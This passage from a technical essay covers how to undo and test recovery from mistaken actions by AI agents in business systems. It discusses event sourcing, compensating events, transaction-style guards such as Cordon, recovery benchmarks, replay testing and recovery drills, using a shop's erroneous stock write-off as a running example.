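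Merging by row works badly for a stock count. Suppose 60 units really are broken, and the agent records the write-off on a branch, reducing the stock from 70 to 10. Meanwhile, order B reduces the live figure from 70 to 62. Both changes affect the same row, so Gou and colleagues' software can stop the merge, keep 62 or accept 10. An event log gives the correct figure, 2, because it stores the two subtractions separately.

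### ESAA: agents that only propose changes

In ESAA, the February 2026 design by dos Santos Filho, agents only propose file changes, and a deterministic program checks, applies and logs them. The program logs a rejection if a proposal has the wrong format or makes a change that the type of task does not permit. The program verifies its records by recomputing the project's task list from the log and comparing a hash of the result with the stored hash.

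Nobody can reopen a finished task. If its result is wrong, an agent reports the issue and the program can create a new task to fix it, much like a compensating event.

dos Santos Filho describes two case studies:

| | Landing page | Clinical dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 9 of 9 | 31 of 50 |
| Events | 49 | 86 |
| Way of working | one task after another | four agents at the same time |
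| Types of event | 15 | 5 |
| File writes in the log | yes | no |
| Rejected proposals | 0 | 0 |

The studies show that agents from several companies can follow the format, which adds an estimated 200 to 500 tokens per call. They leave most questions about undoing changes open, because neither study reversed a change or, since every proposal passed, tested what happens after a rejection. The dashboard's log omits file writes because dos Santos Filho considers them inferable from the events that start and finish a task. But a reader can infer from those events only that an agent changed something, and would need a file's old contents to restore it. The hash covers only the task list, so it would still match if someone had altered the source code.

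The order in which ESAA writes files and logs events also needs testing. Dos Santos Filho says that ESAA records an event before any irreversible effect, but the paper's list of steps puts the file write before the append to the log. A crash between the two would then leave a changed file without a log entry. The paper leaves for future work trials on large projects and ways to resolve conflicts between agents that edit the same file.

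### Cordon: holding effects until the task has been checked

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) describes software that intercepts an agent's tool calls and treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. Changes to files go into a private version of the workspace. The agent can read them there, but the real files stay as they were.
2. Emails and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
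3. The software records which earlier results each action used.
4. At the end of the task, it checks all the changes and waiting actions together.
5. If they pass, it applies the file changes and releases the outside actions. Otherwise it discards them, or asks a person to approve a particular action.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each call separately would miss. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the company's chat channel. Each step is reasonable alone, but the summary may reveal the key. The software can trace the message back to the logs and prevent it from being sent.

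Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused a forbidden effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while the existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26.

That comparison favours Cordon because its developers built the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for and tested each existing defence separately on five workflows. Combining several defences might have stopped more than 14. Still, a second set of tests supports looking beyond single calls. Waghmare and Sufi applied a guard that follows the whole session to recorded runs, including 29 in which they could link an attack to a particular action. The guard would have required approval for that action in all 29, while a simple rule based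 on reading and writing would have done so in 18.

Cordon's effect on speed depended on how the researchers handled approvals:

| Setting | Average task time | Tokens in total | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 seconds | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Approve every request | 31.35 seconds | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 seconds | 1.42 million | 36 |
| Mixture | 31.12 seconds | 1.45 million | 40 |

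When every request was approved, tasks were 22.7% slower on average, including the wait for approval. Token use fell partly because Cordon ended risky tasks early, which would not happen with harmless tasks. On selections from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. It scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% in both cases on the other. The paper gives no task times for these benchmarks, so the delay to ordinary work is unclear.

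The researchers also ran 15 rollback trials using five scripted failures. Cordon restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's restore and reset commands each left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. Adding a command that deletes new files let the task continue in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failed because Git had not restored changed file permissions. Cordon's whole sequence, including the failed step and the final check, took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for Git's, because Cordon does more work before a failure.

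Cordon cannot take back an email after releasing it, and its guarantees do not cover tools whose effects it cannot observe. Its rules might also have allowed the shop's mistaken write-off. They deal mainly with secrets, untrusted instructions, permissions and large deletions, so an agent could misread a damage report without breaking any of them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) adds that a task should meet its own required conditions before its effects become permanent. For example, the shop could require an employee to inspect the goods. But if the 60 units really were broken, the website would keep selling them until the employee had inspected them.

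### How little research tests recovery

The *Always-On Agents* survey of June 2026 helps explain why evidence for choosing between these designs is thin. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it took.

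Even the 27 may give too favourable an impression, because the count combines restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. According to the survey, the last kind is the rarest. The survey searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so it probably did not miss most of that work by looking in the wrong places. But it describes itself as a scoped map and not a census, and it offers little evidence about business software that used event sourcing before agents existed.

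### The case for event sourcing from the start

Fowler's *Event Sourcing* says that retroactive correction and parallel models are "very hard to retrofit" onto a system built without event sourcing. Fowler advises using event sourcing from the start if there is a reasonable chance of needing either one, and considers this an exception to the usual practice of deferring such decisions.

Adding event sourcing later is difficult partly because developers have to find every place in the code that changes the data and make each change go through an event. The missing history is harder to fix. If the shop adopted event sourcing today, last week's write-off would be included in the log's opening balance, and nobody could remove it by replaying the log.

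A company that lets agents change its records has more reason than most to expect such corrections. Microsoft's event-sourcing guidance recommends the pattern for recording why a change was made, and for tasks that may require reversing several updates and replaying some of the steps. arc42 calls event sourcing a decision local to one component, so the shop could use it for stock and keep product descriptions in an ordinary table.

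### The cost in complexity, delay and training

The same Microsoft guidance says that the complexity of event sourcing "isn't justified for most systems". Adopting it constrains every later design decision, and moving to or from it takes a lot of work. Fowler also admits that many programmers find the style awkward, and that ordinary logs can provide an audit trail without it.

Kiehl (2019), in *Don't Let the Internet Dupe You, Event Sourcing is Hard*, gives a more detailed account of leading a team that spent a year building and deploying such a system. The team spent entire sprints (short, fixed work periods) planning how to deploy the system, process messages and retry failures. It also had to write separate code for commands, events, checks and projections. Each projection added another program to update whenever an event type changed. The website's designers also had to adapt, because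 an ordinary form submits many fields at once, while the event log needed small, specific actions.

The history was less useful than Kiehl had expected. Some event types became irrelevant after about a month, and converting or removing them made it impossible to reproduce past states exactly. Most bad data came from ordinary programming errors, which the team could have traced without replaying a log.

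Training takes time as well. Microsoft's *Tales from the Trenches* describes how the person introducing event sourcing at TOPAZ Technologies wrote code live in front of the team and set exercises for every developer. The engineers interviewed by Overeem and colleagues described a steep learning curve.

Kiehl recommends a history table, which keeps the old versions of each row, and estimates that it provides 80% of the value for almost none of the effort. This is an opinion based on experience, and Kiehl was not considering how to undo an agent's actions. The shop's manager could find the earlier figure of 70 in a history table, but it might not contain the reason for the write-off or the refusal of order C. People often can't work out such details later, although Kiehl expects that they can. The hotel's developers, for example, had to guess old booking dates. The shop could add columns for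 the reason and the agent's run, but another program might still change the stock without filling them in.

### Adding event sourcing to a working system

Companies have retrofitted event sourcing to existing systems, though Fowler calls this very hard. Kurrent's *Strategies for migrating to Event Sourcing* lists three ways to do it: using events only for new parts of a system, building a replacement alongside the old part and then switching, or converting one type of entity at a time. Kurrent sells an event store, but it says some parts of a system may not benefit from event sourcing.

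Forbes-Reed (2026), in *Four Refactors and a Funeral*, describes building a replacement at LangWatch, which makes software for monitoring AI applications. The work took five months and four major revisions, including the removal of about 7,000 lines from the first version. The changeover itself took about six weeks:

1. The company sent every incoming event to both the old system and the new one, while customers still saw the old system's data.
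2. Developers compared the results and investigated each difference. This took the longest.
3. They converted the old data into events.
4. They switched customers over one project at a time, with a setting that could switch a project back immediately.
5. After several stable weeks, they turned off the old system.

Writing to both systems introduced some errors. Later, summaries of customers' data began to reset to empty at random. The new system sometimes read an outdated copy of a summary, applied the next event to it and saved the result, which erased what earlier events had added. Fixing this took three days and four attempts. Forbes-Reed reports that the finished system is 300 times faster and lets developers improve old data. But LangWatch changed its database at the same time, which may account for some of the speedup.

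An engineer interviewed by Overeem and colleagues contradicts Fowler's advice to start early. The engineer's team always begins without event sourcing and adds it once they understand the business well enough to trust their model. Waiting avoids many changes to event formats, but nobody can replay the history from before event sourcing was added.

For an existing system, a gateway combined with a record of database changes is a reasonable first step because it starts collecting evidence without a redesign. Event sourcing is worth the effort for records such as stock, accounts and bookings, where many people act on the same figures and a mistake can affect later decisions for weeks. Neither helps much with effects outside the company, where preventing mistakes matters more than recording them.

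### Choosing by kind of operation

A large company will need several of these methods, since one agent may edit files, pay suppliers and change passwords in the same task. The effects of changing access rights are easy to underestimate. If an agent gives a temporary worker access to the customer list, an administrator can restore the old permissions exactly but cannot take back a copy the worker has already made.

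| Operation | Before the agent acts | To undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal record, such as a stock figure | use event sourcing if later decisions depend on it, otherwise a gateway and a record of row changes | append a compensating event, or apply the opposite difference | decisions based on the wrong figure |
| File | save the old contents, or give the agent a private copy | restore the file if nobody has edited it since, otherwise merge | changes by programs outside the file tools |
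| Payment | hold large amounts for approval, log the intention and attach an idempotency key | request the money back as a new, logged operation | fees, or money the recipient keeps |
| Message | hold it until someone has checked the task | send a correction | whatever the recipient has read or done |
| Access right | require approval, save the old permissions and set an expiry date | restore the old permissions, unless someone has changed them since | copied data, and actions taken with the access |

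## Testing whether an undo works

An undo can look successful and still leave damage behind. For example, the product page may show the right stock figure while the supplier packs 90 units that nobody wants. A test should therefore measure four things separately:

- *Removal:* the faulty change no longer affects the current data.
- *Preservation:* the legitimate work that followed the mistake is still there.
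- *Outside effects:* the company has cancelled or accepted each outside effect of the mistake, or has put it on a list for a named employee.
- *Time:* the recovery ends within a limit that the business set beforehand.

Database operators use a recovery-point objective, which limits how much data a recovery may lose, and a recovery-time objective, which limits how long it may take. The survey *Always-On Agents* reports that researchers studying agent memory have not adopted these terms, and it found no shared benchmark for comparing recovery methods.

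Suppose the shop allows one hour for a recovery and its event store holds 200 million events. A remedy can then pass on one measure and fail on another:

| Remedy | Write-off removed | Order B kept | Supplier order and order C dealt with | Within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to event 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Append event 7 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Append event 7, cancel the supplier order, call the customer | yes | yes | yes | only if the supplier answers in time |
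| Replay the whole store without event 3, then correct the messages | yes | yes | yes | no, the replay alone takes 2 hours 47 minutes |

Checking only the final state can miss a repeated action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks a record of every change an agent's calls made. It runs each task twice, with and without a fault, to separate poor recovery from a general inability to do the task. In the main experiment, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs without a fault. When a change succeeded but the reply was lost, the models recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

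### Rebuilding the state and reversing single events

The simplest test rebuilds the stock table from empty and compares it with the live table at the same event number. This can reveal changes that bypassed the log, but not errors in the events themselves. In the shop, both tables show 2 units, so the test passes even though 60 sound units are off sale. In Dudycz's hotel, one event contains a tourist tax of 98 where the rates give 73, and every rebuild reproduces the 98. Finding such errors requires a figure from another source, such as a shelf count or a fresh calculation from the tax rates.

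To test an inverse, developers apply an event, let another writer make a change, and then apply the inverse. The result should match a run in which the first event never happened.

The test includes another writer's change because a reversal that sets the stock back to 70 passes if nothing else has happened, but fails if order B has reserved 8 units in between. Some of the undo methods that Waghmare and Sufi tried on files, Git and SQLite failed in this way.

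The shop's log has five types of event, so there are 25 combinations of an event to undo and an event that comes between it and the undo. Some combinations can't produce matching results. If order C arrives after the write-off, the shop declines it, and the reversal brings the stock back to 70. Without the write-off, the shop would have accepted the order and had 45 units left. The test for this case should pass only if the undo procedure puts order C on an employee's list.

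Developers can identify such conflicts in advance. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) gave each type of user command in their email server a procedure that checks whether it commutes with another command. Two mail deliveries commute, but reading a folder and permanently removing messages from it do not. The server uses these checks to keep simultaneous commands in a safe order. The shop could use similar checks to decide which combinations need a special expected result.

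Sometimes an undo should be refused. In *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, Prakash and Knister describe how people who share a document can undo their own changes, though a conflict with someone else's change may prevent this. A test should pass if the undo is refused and the data is unchanged, and fail if the undo stops halfway. It should also send each inverse twice to check that the second attempt does not add another 60 units.

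### Stopping the process partway

To cancel the supplier order, the shop's program logs the intended cancellation, logs that it is about to send the request, sends the request, receives an answer and logs the outcome. The test stops the program after each step, restarts it, and checks both the log and a simulated supplier.

Three of these stops leave CancellationAttempted as the last event in the log. At the first, the program has not yet sent the request, but at the other two the supplier may already have cancelled the order. The test has to include all three, and the program passes only if it checks with the supplier and records the correct outcome each time.

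Sah and colleagues injected faults at three points around a change and compared four recovery methods. The figures below are for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four multi-step workflows, and cover only tasks the agent completed in fault-free runs.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Change made, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
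| Retry with a local journal | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

All four methods would have scored about the same if the test had included only faults before the change. Faults partway through the change were the hardest because they left half-finished work. Checking first solved only one of the four workflows. In that workflow, the agent could see that a new service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the repair.

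Keys helped little because most of the services did not recognise them. When Sah and colleagues made the services in all 12 test workflows recognise the keys, recovery from a lost reply rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

Their list of possible faults includes a crash during a compensation, but they did not test one. They also injected only one fault per run. A company that relies on compensating actions therefore has to run its own tests of crashes during an undo.

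### Forcing a replay

*Retroactive Event* suggests ending an ordinary test by adding a retroactive event, so that the system has to replay the events the test has already run. Suppose an existing test runs the shop's six events and expects a stock of 2 units. The developers add a delivery of 5 units, dated before event 1. After the replay, the stock should be 7, and the simulated supplier should still have received only one order for 90. Developers can end their other tests the same way, so each new feature also gets a replay test.

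Fowler also proposes processing randomly generated events in shuffled order, though he had not seen anyone do it. The final state should be the same whatever the order, because a system that accepts late events must put each one in its proper place.

The shop's six events would make a poor shuffling test. Folding them only adds and subtracts, so the stock comes to 2 in all 720 possible sequences, even if the software never sorts them. The test needs an event that sets a value, such as a stock count. If an employee counts 62 units after event 6, the final stock should be 62, but software that applies the count just before order B gives 54. The test should also deliver some events twice, and some rejections before the events they reject.

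### Blocking outside calls and reading old events

During a replay, the gateway should return saved answers and send nothing. To test this, developers can replace its outside connection with one that raises an error on any call. Raising an error is more useful than silently dropping the call because it helps developers find the code responsible. They should also block the test machine's network access to catch code that bypasses the gateway. The same test works for a durable execution engine such as Temporal, which should match replayed commands against the saved history instead of issuing them.

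A replay can change what people see even if it sends nothing. Brown and Patterson's server saves a copy or a hash of what each command showed the user, and compares it with the result after replay. It ignores new messages and changes in message order, but detects when a message the user has already seen changes or disappears. A shop could use the same comparison to find customers who saw a price or delivery date that the correction changed.

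Developers test old events by keeping real examples of every format, with the state that each should produce, and running the newest code on them before a release. Event 3 should remove 60 units, so the code that mistook units for cases would remove 720 and fail the test. Developers have to record the expected figure before the code changes, because a figure computed by the new code would contain the same error. The test should also run the undo command on each old event, since the command may need data that early formats lack.

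*Event Sourcing* recommends replaying real events in a test system before an upgrade, and Temporal's users can do this with whole workflows. cljdoc's *Replay Testing* advises saving production histories, replaying them automatically against the current code, and rejecting the new version if anything differs. According to Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes*, a failure typically means that the code can take different paths from the same input. ActiveGraph's strict replay makes a similar comparison for an agent's run.

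### Chronicle: testing a repair against a recorded mistake

After an incident, developers also want to know whether a repaired tool would have stopped the agent. Running the agent again may not answer this, because the model might not repeat its mistake. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replay one part of a recorded run and execute the rest with new code:

1. Developers mark each boundary, a point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step.
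2. Each time the agent reaches a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers repeated visits to the same boundary.
3. The developers choose which visits will run live in the test. All the others return their saved outputs.
4. An assertion then checks what the agent did, such as which tool it called and whether the tool refused.

For the shop, Chronicle would return the model's recorded request to write off 60 units, then run a new version of the tool that requires a photograph of the damage. The test passes if the tool refuses the request.

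Chronicle stops with an error if the new code reaches a saved boundary more or fewer times than the original run did. It does not detect a change in order if the counts stay the same. Unmarked model and tool calls run live without any check.

Chawla and Koul tested six small agents, each with a recorded mistake, such as deleting a production file. In one case, the agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares but read the dollar amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. In all six cases, the original tool failed the test and the repaired one passed. Thirty harmless rewordings also passed. A simpler test returned saved outputs at every boundary, so it never ran the tool's code and failed both the original and repaired tools.

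The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and counted how many the tests noticed:

| Changes to the repaired tools | Number |
|---|---|
| Noticed by the Chronicle tests | 51 |
| Missed, with no effect on the recorded input | 110 |
| Missed, affecting only details that the tests ignored | 31 |

The tests detected 51 of the 82 changes that had an effect, or 62%, while the simpler test detected none. None of the missed changes let the recorded mistake through. But each recording contains only one input, so the shop's test would not show whether the new tool accepts a photograph of the wrong box.

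Recording took 23 microseconds per boundary, and 20 full replays gave identical results. With a real model, Qwen3.5 4B, any slowdown was too small to distinguish from normal variation. But the six agents used simulated models with fixed replies, so the identical replays show only that Chronicle itself is consistent. Chawla and Koul also wrote the mistakes, repairs and assertions together, so the perfect score does not show how many mistakes the method would catch in practice.

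They note one exception to faithful replay, which is a boundary that reads hidden state, such as a clock or a database, because its output depends on more than the saved input. The shop's write-off tool is one because it looks up the stock. If the test runs it live against today's 2 units, the attempt to write off 60 will fail whether or not the photograph rule works. As with a forked run, the developers should give the tool a test copy of the shop with 70 units in stock. Chawla and Koul likewise advise running destructive tools in a sandbox.

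### Recovery drills

In a recovery drill, employees repair planted mistakes in a copy of the production data, event log and snapshots. The gateway connects to simulated suppliers and payment companies. Brown and Patterson note that a true evaluation of their undo system would need human operators, which their 2003 experiments did not include.

The manager responsible for the stock should set the limits before the drill and decide afterwards whether the agent gets the tool. The tool's developers should not decide, because they have an interest in the result. One person plants the mistakes and keeps a list of them. The employees who would handle a real incident then repair them without seeing the list.

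A drill for the write-off tool could go as follows:

1. The organiser makes two copies of the data and runs a recent day's customer orders in both.
2. In one copy, the organiser also plants the agent's mistakes. *Always-On Agents* suggests including false entries, outdated facts, half-finished writes, and retries made after a permission has expired.
3. The employees receive only what they would learn in a real incident, such as a customer's complaint, and start the repair while orders keep arriving.
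4. The organiser compares the repaired copy with the one that never had the mistakes.

| Measure | What to check | Result that should stop the agent from getting the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | stock figures in both copies | a planted mistake still affects the stock |
| Preservation | legitimate orders before and after the repair | any of them is missing or altered |
| Outside effects | the simulated companies' records and the employees' list | an unwanted effect is missing from the list, or the repair duplicated one |
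| Time | from the first complaint to the last correction | the repair exceeds the limit |

Even a well-repaired copy may differ from the copy without the write-off. For example, order C stays declined in the repaired copy but goes through in the other. That difference is acceptable if the employees have listed order C and arranged to call the customer.

Orders should keep arriving at their normal rate during the test because they can greatly lengthen a recovery. Brown and Patterson's server replayed about 8.8 commands a second, while 10,000 simulated users sent up to 6.7 new ones a second. At those rates, replaying half an hour of traffic takes about 23 minutes if no new commands arrive, but about 96 minutes if new ones keep joining the queue. Restoring the earlier state took nearly ten more minutes.

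One successful drill is weak evidence that an undo works. If employees repair 20 independent mistakes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 mistakes, the upper limit falls to about 5%. The mistakes must differ, since repeating one case reveals little about the others.

If a repair fails only because it takes too long, the shop might still let the agent write off a few units at once, provided that a smaller mistake can be left uncorrected for longer. After any other failure, the agent should not get the write-off tool until the shop has fixed the procedure and passed a new drill. In the meantime, the agent can use the quarantine tool or submit each write-off for an employee's approval. The shop should repeat the drill whenever it changes the tool, the model, the event format or an automatic rule that reacts to write-offs.
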